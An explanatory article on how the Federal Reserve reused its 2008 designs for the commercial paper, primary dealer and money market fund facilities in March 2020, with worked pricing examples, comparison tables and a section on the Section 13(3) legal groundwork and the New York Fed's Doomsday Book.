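# How the Federal Reserve reused its 2008 emergency lending plans in March 2020, and what an AI equivalent would look like

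## What did the Federal Reserve build in 2008, and what broke again in March 2020?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, sets short-term interest rates and lends to banks. In a crisis it can also open emergency facilities, which are lending or purchase programmes with published terms for a particular class of borrowers or assets. It built several of these from scratch during the 2008 financial crisis. On 17 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic closed much of the economy, it announced new versions of three of them. One bought short-term company debt, one lent to securities dealers, and one provided cash to money market funds through banks. Fed staff reused the designs, legal groundwork and operating arrangements of the earlier programmes. It is unclear how much time this saved, since each revived facility took longer to go from announcement to opening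 than its 2008 original. Governments preparing for an emergency involving AI face a similar question about how much a ready-made plan would help.

### How the three markets connect

Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies and banks sell to raise cash for days or months. A manufacturer might sell some to cover payroll until its customers pay. Most issuers repay maturing paper by selling more, so they depend on finding new buyers. Most commercial paper is unsecured, so normally only firms with strong credit ratings can sell it. Asset-backed commercial paper is instead secured by a pool of loans or other assets, and before 2008 most of it raised money for financial institutions. The whole commercial paper market peaked at $2.1 trillion in mid-2007 and stood at about $1.1 trillion in early 2020, according to the New York Fed's *Policy Actions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022).

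Money market funds have historically been the largest group of buyers. A prime money market fund pools investors' cash and invests it in short-term private debt, including commercial paper and bank certificates of deposit. Investors treat their shares as cash and expect to be able to withdraw it immediately, but the average maturity of a prime fund's holdings in February 2020 was about a month. Normally, the fund pays departing investors with the proceeds of debt that has just matured. If many leave at once, it has to sell paper before it matures, perhaps at a loss that falls on the investors who stay. Each investor therefore has a reason to leave before the others.

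Primary dealers are securities firms that trade directly with the New York Fed and make markets in government and other bonds. To make a market, a dealer quotes prices to both buyers and sellers and holds inventory between trades. Dealers finance much of that inventory through repo, in which a dealer sells a security and agrees to buy it back later for slightly more, so the sale works as a secured loan. In tri-party repo, a clearing bank sits between the two sides and looks after the securities. Prime funds also lend through repo, which made up close to a fifth of the average prime fund's portfolio in February 2020.

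Suppose investors start pulling money out of a prime fund. The fund hoards its incoming cash and stops buying commercial paper. Even a profitable company with $100 million of paper due on Tuesday then finds no buyer for the new paper it needs to sell to repay the old, or finds one who will lend for only a few days at a much higher rate. The fund also tries to sell some of its existing paper to a dealer. The dealer would have to borrow to buy it, and its own lenders are pulling back, so it bids low or declines to bid. Other funds' paper is now harder to sell too, which gives their investors a reason to leave.

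### Why ordinary Fed lending did not reach them

A central bank can break this chain by acting as lender of last resort. It lends cash, against good collateral, to sound borrowers who cannot get it elsewhere because everyone is rushing for cash at once. It usually charges a rate that becomes unattractive once markets recover, so borrowers return to private lenders on their own.

The Fed's standing lending tool is the discount window, where only banks and other deposit-taking institutions can borrow. Most primary dealers do not qualify, even those in the same group as a bank, and neither do money market funds, manufacturers or retailers. Banks that issue commercial paper can use the window, but that does little to help everyone else in the commercial paper market.

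On Sunday 15 March 2020, the Fed tried lending to banks in the hope that they would pass the money along. It cut the discount window's main lending rate by 1.5 percentage points to 0.25 percent and offered loans of up to 90 days (Clarida, Duygan-Bump and Scotti, *The COVID-19 Crisis and the Federal Reserve's Policy Response*, 2021). Lorie Logan, who managed the Fed's market operations, warned colleagues the same day that the liquidity might not reach the commercial paper market (Federal Reserve, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, transcript, 2020).

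When a money market fund borrows, its debt rises relative to its assets, which magnifies any loss for its shareholders and gives them another reason to run. So in 2008, and again in 2020, the Fed lent to banks on condition that they bought assets from the funds. For all three facilities, it relied on Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows lending beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent" circumstances.

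### Three breakdowns in 2008

The dealer facility came first. By March 2008, lenders in the tri-party repo market were worried about how much dealers stood to lose on subprime mortgages, the home loans made to borrowers with weak credit. A dealer that cannot renew its repo loans has to sell its inventory almost immediately, and the investment bank Bear Stearns came close to bankruptcy. The Fed set up the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF) that month to keep the trouble from spreading to other firms. Dealers borrowed about $40 billion, repaid all of it by the middle of the year, and borrowed more than $140 billion in September.

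Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund, wrote down its $785 million of Lehman's commercial paper, which made up a little over 1 percent of its assets. The fund's shares fell below the $1 that investors had taken for granted. Only one money market fund had "broken the buck" in this way before. Investors pulled $117 billion out of prime funds over the following week, according to *Commercial Paper Funding Facility (US)*, a case study in Yale's New Bagehot collection on crisis programmes. On 19 September the Fed announced its money fund facility, then called the AMLF, which lent to banks so that they could buy asset-backed commercial paper from the funds. The Treasury separately offered to guarantee fund investors against losses.

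Protecting the funds did not get them to buy commercial paper again. A month after Lehman's failure, outstanding commercial paper had fallen by $300 billion, with paper from banks and other financial institutions making up 70 percent of the drop. Borrowers were renewing about three-quarters of the remaining paper every day, whereas maturities of 30 days or more had been usual. On 7 October the Fed announced the Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF), which bought three-month paper through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that the New York Fed funded with loans. By January 2009 the vehicle held $350 billion of commercial paper, a fifth of the total outstanding.

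### From 6 March to 18 March 2020

On the evening of Monday 2 March 2020, the Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed's rate-setting body, held an unscheduled call about the coronavirus. Share prices had dropped and new corporate bond issues had nearly stopped, but Logan told the members that money markets had "been resilient" (Federal Reserve, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 2, 2020*, 2020). The Committee cut interest rates by half a percentage point the next morning. By Friday 6 March, investors were withdrawing money from prime funds.

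Institutional investors pulled out of prime funds faster than households did. By 26 March, institutional prime funds had lost 33 percent of their December 2019 assets and retail ones 10 percent. Part of the explanation is a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2014 to make runs less likely. If a prime fund's weekly liquid assets (roughly, what it can turn into cash within a week) fell below 30 percent of its total, the fund could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2 percent or suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days. This gave investors a reason to leave before the fund could do either. Cipriani and La Spada (2020), in *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, found that institutional investors ran pre-emptively based on fundamentals, while retail investors copied others. Among domestic institutional funds, a liquid share 10 percentage points lower at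 the end of 2019 was associated with additional outflows of 1.1 percentage points a day. The rule cannot be the full explanation, because other short-term bond funds with no such fees or limits on withdrawals also had large outflows that month.

The Fed first tried lending more to dealers. It expanded its repo lending from 9 March and began offering three-month loans on Thursday 12 March. Dealers took only about $100 billion, which Logan said was at the low end of her expectations. Clients had been selling them older Treasury bonds that the dealers could not resell, and they were unwilling to hold more even with longer funding. So on Friday 13 March the New York Fed bought $37 billion of Treasuries outright, in six operations over five hours. Logan said this was three times its previous daily record.

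This doesn't quite fit the simple chain, in which dealers stop buying because nobody will finance them. For Treasuries, funding was evidently not the main constraint. But the Fed made repo loans only against government and government-backed securities, and dealers had no comparable source of funding for corporate bonds, municipal bonds or commercial paper. By mid-April they had borrowed more than $35 billion from the new dealer facility, mostly against those kinds of assets.

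That same Friday, the commercial paper market nearly stopped. Issuance at maturities beyond one week had "almost dried up", Logan told the Committee on Sunday, and the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020) describe liquidity as "nearly nonexistent". Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, had received calls and emails over the weekend from large, well-established companies that could not borrow what they wanted, at least one of them with a top credit rating. She asked when the Fed should consider a dedicated commercial paper facility. Logan replied that the measures before the Committee would not necessarily stem the pressure in that market. She had already mentioned that some people in the markets were raising the possibility of bringing back the crisis-era facilities, and John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said staff were closely studying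 the options for commercial paper. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed thought the situation was becoming a classic case for a lender of last resort, and said the Fed knew how to respond.

Not every company was in trouble. Loretta Mester of the Cleveland Fed had heard from a large maker of household products that was renewing its commercial paper without difficulty. The New York Fed's later review found no visible fall in issuance, although the amount of paper outstanding did decline from March. These accounts may well be consistent, because a company that borrows for three days has to sell new paper three days later to keep the funding. When companies shift to very short maturities, issuance can stay high even as they become more exposed.

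Prices are easier to interpret, and the usual measure is the spread, which is the gap between a borrower's interest rate and a near-riskless rate. The spread for top-rated non-financial companies borrowing for three months averaged 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in 2019 and was ten times as wide by 17 March 2020.

At its Sunday meeting, the Committee cut its policy rate to near zero and promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage-backed securities. The Fed announced the commercial paper and dealer facilities on Tuesday 17 March and the money fund facility, renamed the MMLF, on Wednesday. Withdrawals from prime funds then slowed but did not stop immediately, and by 26 March domestic prime funds had lost $143 billion. Offshore prime funds, which are based in Europe but invest in dollars, lost another $100 billion, or 27 percent of their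 assets.

| | September 2008 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assets lost by domestic prime funds | 18% | 19% (6 to 26 March) |
| Growth of domestic government money market funds | $334 billion (36%) | $827 billion (31%) |
| Gap between overnight second-tier company paper and a Fed benchmark rate | 3.8 percentage points (16 September) | 3.2 percentage points (17 March) |
| Non-government securities financed in tri-party repo | $600 billion (August) | $340 billion |

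The two percentages in the first row use slightly different baselines, August 2008 and December 2019, but the runs were clearly of similar scale relative to the industry. The 2008 run was larger in dollars because prime funds had shrunk by 2020. In both runs, much of the money moved into government funds, which hold Treasuries and similar assets, so it stayed in the money fund industry but stopped reaching companies.

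### Where the two shocks came from

The 2008 crisis began in the financial sector. Losses on mortgages weakened dealers and banks, their lenders became afraid to lend, and eventually companies that had nothing to do with mortgages lost their funding too. In 2020 the trouble started at companies outside finance. Shutdowns cut their revenue while their bills kept coming, so they drew on bank credit lines and tried to sell more short-term debt just as prime funds were pulling back. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the Fed's Response* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that new claims for unemployment insurance reached 16.8 million in the three weeks to 4 April. Several participants in the Fed's March meetings contrasted the shock with 2008, noting that this one "arose in the nonfinancial sector", the ABA Banking Journal reported when the minutes came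 out.

Between 6 and 18 March 2020, the spread on overnight borrowing rose by one percentage point for highly rated non-financial companies, but by only 0.05 percentage points for financial firms with the same rating. Banks had entered the pandemic with far more capital than they had in 2008, although Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, complained on 15 March that they were acting as if they were hoarding it.

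Sources differ on how much fear of default contributed. *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress*, a study in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describes credit quality as "not an obvious concern" in the 2020 run on prime funds. But Logan saw investors demanding extra compensation for default risk in commercial paper, and the minutes describe especially sharp rate rises for energy and transport companies. These accounts can both be true, because no fund in March 2020 held the equivalent of Lehman's debt, but investors could still doubt whether an airline would survive six months without passengers.

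The Fed's 2008 commercial paper facility bought only top-rated paper, but in March 2020 the pressure was strongest in the lower-rated part of the market. Andreas Lehnert, director of the Fed's financial stability division, told Daly on 15 March that this part had grown a lot since 2008 and that its issuers seemed to be in the most acute difficulty.

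## What was copied from 2008, and what was changed?

When the Fed announced the new commercial paper facility on 17 March 2020, it kept most of the 2008 terms, including the limit to top-rated issuers. Boyarchenko, Crump and colleagues (2022), who reviewed the revived facility for the New York Fed, write that it drew on the "legal, trading, investment, custodial, administrative, and risk management blueprints" of the original. The law firm Chapman and Cutler (2020) told its clients that the commercial paper and dealer facilities "closely mirror" the 2008 versions. The money fund facility also kept its old structure but accepted a much wider range of assets, and the Fed had widened the list twice more by the end of the facility's first day.

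### Selling $100 million of commercial paper

In both 2008 and 2020, the New York Fed lent money to a special purpose vehicle, which bought commercial paper. According to Yale New Bagehot, the Fed used this structure because it did not normally handle this kind of security or lend to many of the kinds of company that issued it.

Suppose a manufacturer with a top credit rating has $400 million of commercial paper outstanding in April 2020, equal to its peak in the year to 16 March 2020. Of this, $100 million falls due on Tuesday 14 April, the facility's first day of buying, and no private investor will buy new three-month paper to replace it.

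The manufacturer first has to register. The New York Fed posted the forms on 6 April. According to the New York Fed's *FAQs*, an issuer had to submit financial documents, certify that it was not insolvent, and ask its issuing and paying agent, the bank that handles its paper, to verify how much it could sell. The Federal Reserve set each issuer's limit at the most paper it had outstanding on any day between 16 March 2019 and 16 March 2020, and paper held by other investors counted towards that limit. The manufacturer's limit is therefore $400 million. Other investors still hold $300 million of its paper, so it can sell the vehicle $100 million. It pays a registration fee of 0.1 percent of the limit, or $400,000.

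To sell on the first day, it had to do all this by 9 April, according to a New York Fed statement that EACCNY (2020), a European-American business chamber, reposted. Later entrants had to register two business days before selling, as in 2008.

On 14 April the manufacturer asks a primary dealer to sell the paper to the vehicle. The manufacturer has to use a dealer even if it normally sells directly to investors. The dealer enters the trade on an electronic platform the market already uses for new commercial paper. PIMCO, an investment firm, acts as the vehicle's transaction agent and investment manager. State Street, a bank that looks after other institutions' assets, holds the paper and keeps the accounts. The New York Fed lends the vehicle the money to buy the paper, and the trade settles the same day through the market's usual clearing system.

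The vehicle pays less than face value and receives the full amount at maturity, which is how commercial paper normally pays interest. The Fed set the discount by adding a spread to the three-month overnight index swap (OIS) rate, which roughly reflects where traders expect overnight interest rates to average over the next three months. Suppose that rate is 0.10 percent. Adding the spread of 110 basis points gives 1.20 percent a year. The market counts a year as 360 days, so 90 days of borrowing costs

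$100 million × 1.20% × 90/360 = $300,000.

The manufacturer receives $99.7 million on 14 April and repays $100 million on 13 July. The vehicle then repays the New York Fed.

In this example the fee costs more than the interest. Together they come to $700,000, or about 2.8 percent a year if the manufacturer sells only once. The fee's structure had not changed since 2008, but Boyarchenko and colleagues report that market participants resisted it more in 2020. Lower interest may be the reason. In 2008 the same company would have paid at least $500,000 in interest and surcharge on the sale, so a $400,000 fee would have stood out less.

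The fee works like the one a bank charges to keep a credit line open. By the end of the first week of registration in October 2008, 79 issuers had paid $580 million in fees. At a rate of 0.1 percent, this gave them the right to sell up to $580 billion of paper to the vehicle. The fees also gave the vehicle some money before it had bought any paper.

Investors who already held commercial paper could not sell it to the vehicle in 2020. But an issuer could sell new paper to the vehicle and use the proceeds to buy back its old paper from them, so a money market fund might still get its cash early if the issuer agreed.

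### The commercial paper terms that changed

On 17 March the Fed set the spread at 200 basis points, the full cost of selling unsecured paper to the 2008 facility. Six days later it cut the spread to 110, which saved the manufacturer in the example $225,000. Boyarchenko and colleagues attribute the cut to market conditions and the pricing of the other facilities then active. With the reference rate near zero, the new price was close to the 1.25 percent that banks paid to borrow against commercial paper at the money fund facility.

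The 2008 price had more parts. The Federal Reserve's *CPFF Terms and Conditions* set a spread of 100 basis points for unsecured paper, plus a surcharge of another 100 basis points that the issuer paid up front on each sale. The surcharge worked as an insurance premium, because unsecured paper gave the Fed no collateral to claim. An issuer could avoid the surcharge by getting a government guarantee for its debt. Asset-backed paper had a spread of 300 basis points and no surcharge. New York Fed economists and PIMCO analysts had estimated losses under severe stress at 1.03 to 1.38 percent of the portfolio. The vehicle built up a cushion against such losses from fees and interest, whereas in 2020 the Treasury put in money at the start.

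The revived facility charged the same spread for asset-backed and unsecured paper. At the revised price, the spread on $100 million of paper for three months cost either kind of issuer $275,000. In 2008, it would have cost an unsecured issuer $500,000, including the surcharge, and an asset-backed issuer $750,000. Asset-backed paper had shrunk to a small part of the market by 2020, so there was less reason to price it separately.

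| Commercial paper facility | 2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | CPFF LLC | CP Funding Facility II LLC |
| Manager and custodian | PIMCO and State Street | PIMCO and State Street |
| Paper bought | Three-month, top-rated, unsecured or asset-backed | The same, plus municipal paper and one sale by an issuer downgraded after 17 March |
| Cost above the reference rate, unsecured | 200 basis points, including surcharge | 200, then 110 |
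| Cost above the reference rate, asset-backed | 300 basis points | 200, then 110 |
| Cost above the reference rate, downgraded issuer | Not eligible | 200 basis points in the revised terms |
| Registration fee | 0.1% of the issuer's limit | 0.1% of the issuer's limit |
| Issuer's limit | Most paper outstanding, January to August 2008 | Most paper outstanding, 16 March 2019 to 16 March 2020 |
| Route to the vehicle | Primary dealers | Primary dealers, with seven other firms added from September 2020 |

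The exception for downgraded issuers was new. Rating agencies were likely to downgrade companies whose customers had disappeared, and a company that lost its top rating would have lost access to the facility just when it needed it. So the Fed let an issuer that had been top-rated on 17 March sell to the facility once after a downgrade. According to *Commercial Paper Funding Facility*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the issuer still had to hold at least a second-tier rating, from two agencies if more than one major agency rated it. If the manufacturer had been downgraded, it would have paid $525,000 in interest on its $100 million and gained three months to find other funding.

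This helped companies that the pandemic might push out of the top tier, but not those already in the second tier on 17 March. In late 2008 top-tier paper made up nearly 90 percent of the market, so a limit at that level excluded little. Second-tier paper had grown since then, so the same limit excluded more of the market in 2020.

On 23 March the Fed also made commercial paper from states and cities eligible, as they faced falling revenue and rising costs. In May it began to accept ratings from three more agencies, one of them for insurers only, provided the issuer also had a qualifying rating from one of the original three. In July it invited smaller dealers to apply, and the first joined in September. Issuers had used the facility mostly in its first few weeks, so the May and July changes probably did more to prepare for a second wave of trouble, or to treat firms fairly, than to ease the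 March emergency.

In 2020 the New York Fed hired PIMCO and State Street, which had helped create the original facility, for the same roles they had in 2008. It had named PIMCO on 8 October 2008, the day after it announced the facility, and PIMCO advised on the set-up and managed the purchases. State Street did all the vehicle's administration because the vehicle had no employees. Both firms signed their agreements on 20 October, a week before the first purchase.

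### Lending to dealers for 90 days instead of overnight

The dealer facility needed less new infrastructure because primary dealers already traded with the New York Fed and borrowed through tri-party repo. The Fed could therefore take the place of a private lender in a market that was still operating.

Suppose in late March 2020 a dealer owns $100 million of highly rated corporate bonds, and its usual lenders will finance them for only a few days. The dealer delivers the bonds to the clearing bank, which holds them on the Fed's behalf. The Fed lends less than the bonds are worth, to protect itself if their price falls. If that margin is 5 percent, the dealer receives $95 million. It pays the primary credit rate, the discount window's main rate, which was then 0.25 percent a year. Borrowing for 90 days costs the dealer about $59,000 in interest.

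The loan has full recourse, so the Fed can claim the dealer's other assets if the collateral doesn't cover the debt. If the dealer fails and the bonds sell for only $85 million, the Fed can still pursue the firm for the missing $10 million.

*The Primary Dealer Credit Facility* (Martin and McLaughlin, 2021) describes the facility as in effect a discount window for firms that could not use the real one. Its margins followed the discount window's, but with fewer categories because of operational limits at the clearing bank. The list of acceptable securities also mostly followed the window's, with the main exception of shares, which dealers regularly finance in tri-party repo but banks cannot pledge at the window.

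| Dealer facility | 2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Primary dealers | Primary dealers |
| Route | Tri-party repo | Tri-party repo |
| Interest rate | Primary credit rate | Primary credit rate |
| Longest loan | Overnight | 90 days |
| Collateral | Widened on 14 September 2008 to include debt below investment grade | Investment-grade debt and a broad range of shares |

The biggest change was the length of the loans. The original facility lent only overnight, but the new one lent for up to 90 days, to match the longer discount window loans that the Fed had offered banks two days earlier, on 15 March.

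Dealers strongly preferred longer loans. Martin and McLaughlin found that 96 percent of the dollars lent went out for a week or more, and that 41 percent of loans ran for more than 84 days. The first figure may understate the preference, because a dealer who renews an overnight loan every morning adds to the total lent each time, which gives overnight borrowing extra weight.

The reason for this isn't obvious. A dealer with an overnight loan from the Fed can usually renew it the next day, as dealers did in 2008, and the Fed is unlikely to panic and pull its money out. Longer loans from the Fed were valuable because the cost of borrowing privately for one or three months against corporate bonds and similar securities had risen sharply, but renewing overnight loans would also have met some of that need.

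The liquidity coverage ratio, a rule that regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis, partly explains why the Fed offered dealers loans of up to 90 days in 2020 rather than only overnight loans. The rule requires large banking groups, which own many of the primary dealers, to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the cash that could flow out during 30 days of stress. A loan counts against the borrower only once it is due within 30 days, so a 90-day loan doesn't count until its last month, and a dealer could renew its Fed loan before then. Relying on overnight loans would have lowered the group's ratio even if the Fed was certain to renew them.

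The price would have given dealers another reason to choose the longest loan. They paid the primary credit rate whether they borrowed for one day or 90, and they could repay early if they found cheaper funding.

Martin and McLaughlin conclude that longer loans made the 2020 facility better at calming the tri-party market than an overnight one would have been. They infer this from the pattern of borrowing, since there was no overnight-only version in 2020 to compare it with. The inference seems reasonable, and the liquidity rule strengthens it, because an exact copy of the 2008 facility would have been awkward for dealers under regulations that did not exist when the Fed designed it.

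The Fed was more cautious about collateral in 2020 than it had been at the height of the 2008 crisis. After Lehman failed, the original facility accepted securities rated below investment grade, and it still did when it closed. The revived facility excluded them.

### Getting cash to money market funds through banks

Through the money fund facility, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston lent a bank the money to buy some of the assets of a fund that needed cash. Yale New Bagehot's *The Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (US)* illustrates the 2008 version with a $1,000 sale, and the same steps apply to a larger sale in 2020.

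Suppose a prime fund paid $99 million in December 2019 for six-month commercial paper that will repay $100 million. The fund values the paper at amortized cost, which rises steadily from the purchase price to the final repayment. By 23 March 2020, halfway through the term, that value is $99.5 million, but in the frozen market a buyer will pay only $98.5 million. If the fund sells at that price, its remaining investors lose $1 million, which gives more of them a reason to withdraw.

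A bank buys the paper for $99.5 million instead. The Boston Fed lends the bank $99.5 million for the three months until the paper matures, and takes the paper as collateral with no margin. At 1.25 percent, the bank pays about $311,000 in interest. In June the issuer repays $100 million, and the bank keeps roughly $189,000 after interest. The loan is non-recourse, so if the issuer defaults, the bank hands the paper to the Boston Fed and owes nothing more.

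The arrangement depended on each of these terms. A lower purchase price would have hurt the fund's remaining investors. A margin on the loan would have forced the bank to put in its own cash, and a loan with recourse would have left it with the risk of default on paper it had bought mainly to help someone else. Regulators also relaxed capital rules so that the purchases would not lower the banks' capital ratios.

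In 2008 banks borrowed at the primary credit rate. In 2020 they paid that rate only on loans against government securities. They paid 0.25 percentage points more on loans against short-term municipal debt and 1 percentage point more on loans against other assets, including commercial paper, which is how Chapman and Cutler arrived at 1.25 percent. The bank in the example would have kept about $438,000 if it had borrowed at the primary credit rate. Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), economists at the New York and Boston Feds, link the higher rates to the Fed's practice of charging a penalty rate on emergency credit so that borrowers repay quickly.

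The higher rate limited what banks could profitably buy. Banks had to pay the fund's amortized cost, so they earned the yield at which the fund had bought the paper. They would have lost money on anything a fund had bought at a yield below 1.25 percent, and yields on some new paper may well have fallen that low after the Fed cut interest rates on 3 March. Paper from before the cut was more attractive.

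| Money fund facility | 2008 (AMLF) | 2020 (MMLF) |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Boston Fed | Boston Fed |
| Borrowers | Banks, bank holding companies and their securities firms | The same |
| Eligible funds | US money market funds | US prime funds, then tax-exempt funds too |
| Assets accepted | Asset-backed commercial paper | Six broad types by 23 March, including certificates of deposit |
| Price the fund received for commercial paper | Amortized cost | Amortized cost |
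| Loan rate | Primary credit rate | Primary credit rate plus 0, 25 or 100 basis points |
| Longest loan | 120 days for banks, 270 for other borrowers | 12 months |
| Margin on collateral | None | None |
| Recourse to the borrower | None | None |

In both years the Fed accepted commercial paper that banks had bought since the day it announced the lending. The Federal Reserve's *Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (2020), a later version of the term sheet, allowed banks to pledge paper bought on or after 18 March, although lending did not begin until 23 March. A bank that trusted the announcement could therefore buy paper from a fund on Thursday 19 March and borrow against it the following Monday.

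### Three lists of assets in five days

The Fed limited the 2008 facility to asset-backed commercial paper because that market was large and under severe strain. The 2020 version, announced on 18 March, also accepted unsecured commercial paper and Treasury and agency securities (Federal Reserve, 2020). On 20 March the Fed added short-term municipal debt and allowed banks to buy from tax-exempt funds, which invest mainly in state and city debt (Boston Fed, *Federal Reserve Board expands Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility*). On 23 March, as the facility opened, the Fed added negotiable certificates of deposit, which are bank deposits that investors can trade, and variable-rate demand notes, a form of municipal debt that holders can hand back for repayment. Banks could pledge these last two from 25 March.

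Of the assets that the 2008 terms had not allowed, certificates of deposit mattered most. On 25 March banks pledged $18 billion of assets, the most on any day, and 53 percent of that was certificates of deposit. Both figures slightly overstate demand, because banks that bought certificates on 23 and 24 March had to hold them until the 25th, so that day's total may include three days of purchases. Over the facility's life, certificates made up 36 percent of the assets pledged, while asset-backed paper, the only kind of asset allowed in 2008, made up 44 percent.

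More than half of the assets pledged in 2020 would therefore have been ineligible under the original terms. Anadu and colleagues found that at the end of February, the funds that later used the 2020 facility held an average of 12.5 percent of their portfolios in asset-backed paper, 26 percent in certificates of deposit and 35 percent in unsecured commercial paper. If the Fed had reopened the 2008 facility unchanged, the average of these funds could have sold about an eighth of its assets through it.

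It is harder to see why the first list left certificates out. The reason may be that the banks that issue them could already borrow at the discount window. Those loans would help a bank repay certificates that were falling due, but not a fund that needed cash immediately and held a certificate with three months left to run.

Government securities were on every version of the 2020 list, but they don't appear in the breakdown of what banks pledged. Presumably funds could sell Treasuries elsewhere, or preferred to keep them as their most liquid assets. Adding them did no obvious harm, but lengthening the list helped only when it added assets that funds could not otherwise sell.

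The Fed had also tightened the rules of the 2008 facility after it opened. In April 2009 it stopped accepting paper that any rating agency had placed below the top tier. In June it required a fund to have lost at least 5 percent of its assets to withdrawals in a day, or 10 percent within five business days, because some funds appeared to have used the facility without facing serious withdrawals. The 2020 facility had neither restriction. Two top ratings were enough, as they had been originally, and a fund did not have to prove that its investors were leaving. The original rules were probably the better ones to copy for an emergency, because the June 2009 test required a certificate from the fund's transfer agent and would have kept out a fund that wanted to raise cash before a run began.

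Fed staff in 2020 also had a record of a failed design. On 3 October 2008 the Fed approved a facility to lend directly to money market funds rather than through banks. It then consulted the industry and learned that some funds had no authority to borrow, while others feared that news of a loan would frighten their investors. It cancelled the facility a week later without making a loan. In March 2020 the Fed lent through banks from the start.

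### Copied, adjusted and rebuilt

Some parts are hard to classify, such as the list of assets that the money fund facility accepted. The list could count as an adjustment because it still included asset-backed commercial paper. But most of what banks pledged was of types the Fed had added, so the list belongs with the parts that the Fed rebuilt.

| | Copied | Adjusted | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
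| Commercial paper facility | Purchases through a vehicle, sales through dealers, choice of outside firms, three-month maturity, registration fee | Price, treatment of downgraded issuers, municipal paper, dates for issuers' limits | The vehicle itself, the register of issuers, protection against losses |
| Dealer facility | Tri-party repo, borrowers, interest rate | Length of loans, collateral list | Nothing substantial |
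| Money fund facility | Boston Fed as lender, banks as buyers, amortized cost, no margin, no recourse | Loan rate, longest loan, eligible funds | List of assets |

The commercial paper facility had the most complete plans but needed the most rebuilding. Its vehicle and register of issuers had existed only for the earlier emergency. The New York Fed dissolved the first vehicle in August 2010, a few months after cutting back PIMCO's contract. Staff in 2020 knew how to set up a vehicle and what to ask of issuers, but they still had to create a new vehicle, and every company had to register from scratch.

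The other two facilities depended on arrangements that had stayed in use. The dealer facility relied on tri-party repo, through which dealers borrowed every day. In 2008 the Boston Fed had run the money fund facility's lending on the discount window's paperwork, which banks sign in ordinary times so they can borrow if needed. This probably helps explain why the dealer facility opened on 20 March and the money fund facility on 23 March, while the commercial paper facility took until 14 April. It can't be the whole reason, because the commercial paper facility was also the most complicated of the three and had taken longer to open than the money fund facility in 2008.

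The 2008 asset list was easy to copy, but it was out of date. Money market funds report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every month. Anyone comparing the list with those reports before the 2020 crisis could have seen that it left out certificates of deposit, which made up about a quarter of a typical prime fund.

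## How was the legal groundwork reused after the law had changed?

Congress rewrote Section 13(3), the clause behind all three 2008 facilities, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed therefore could not simply reissue its old authorisations in March 2020, and its lawyers had to check each design against the new conditions. The three revived facilities could meet those conditions without much trouble, mainly because each had been open to a whole class of borrowers from the start. It is harder to tell how much anyone used the legal opinions from 2008, because hardly any are public.

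### Four conditions for an emergency loan

Four conditions applied in both crises. The Board of Governors, the Fed's governing body, had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", and at least five of its members had to vote for the lending. The regional Reserve Bank making the loan had to be satisfied with the loan's security and have evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.

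Most of this is a matter of judgement. *What Is in the Federal Reserve's Doomsday Book?* (Kuvvet, 2024) points out that even the New York Fed's own manual of emergency powers does not define how abnormal conditions must be to count as exigent. The vote involves the least judgement, and Congress made it easier in 2001 by allowing the available members to act by unanimous vote when there are fewer than five.

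Whether security is satisfactory depends on what the Reserve Bank could recover if the borrower failed. Michael Held, who was the New York Fed's general counsel in 2020, cited city and state debt as a hard case in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2022). Cities fall under different bankruptcy rules from companies, and a central bank that tried to collect from a city would face political trouble.

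Collecting evidence that borrowers cannot get credit elsewhere could take weeks if a Reserve Bank had to see a rejection letter from each one. Regulation A, the Fed's rulebook for its own lending, now lets the Reserve Bank rely on general conditions in a market or on the borrower's own certification. For example, a lack of buyers for three-month commercial paper is evidence for every company that needs to sell some.

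### The Doomsday Book

Held called Section 13(3) an "old, dusty provision" that nobody had really used for a long time before 2008. But the New York Fed's lawyers had been preparing to use it for years. Since the early 1990s they had kept a collection of emergency documents called the Doomsday Book, on paper and later also on discs. Kuvvet reports that the bank's general counsel controlled what went into it, and that neither the Board nor any other Reserve Bank had anything comparable.

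The New York Fed's *Doomsday Book* (2006), the earlier of two editions now partly public, held template loan agreements, draft resolutions for the Board, legal opinions and accounts of past crises. A committee of Fed lawyers had drafted the standard Section 13(3) loan agreement in 1988, and lawyers rewrote it in 1996, 1999 and 2001. The editors logged what they removed and why, including a "Stone-Age Clearing Agreement" they dropped because hardly anyone used paper securities any more. They also noted that, without an online connection, the New York Fed could probably process only 20 to 30 outgoing payments a day for an emergency borrower.

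In most of the opinions on the bank's powers, the lawyers considered only whether a Reserve Bank could do something, not whether it should. They concluded that its powers were "far greater than is commonly supposed". But the book's introduction warns that every crisis is different and that the agreements will probably need changes each time.

The best-known use came on Friday 14 March 2008, when the New York Fed lent money to JPMorgan Chase, which lent it on to Bear Stearns to get the firm through the weekend. Kuvvet quotes the memoir of Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed. Geithner credited the idea to his general counsel, Thomas Baxter, "taking a page from the Doomsday Book", which Baxter had helped to write.

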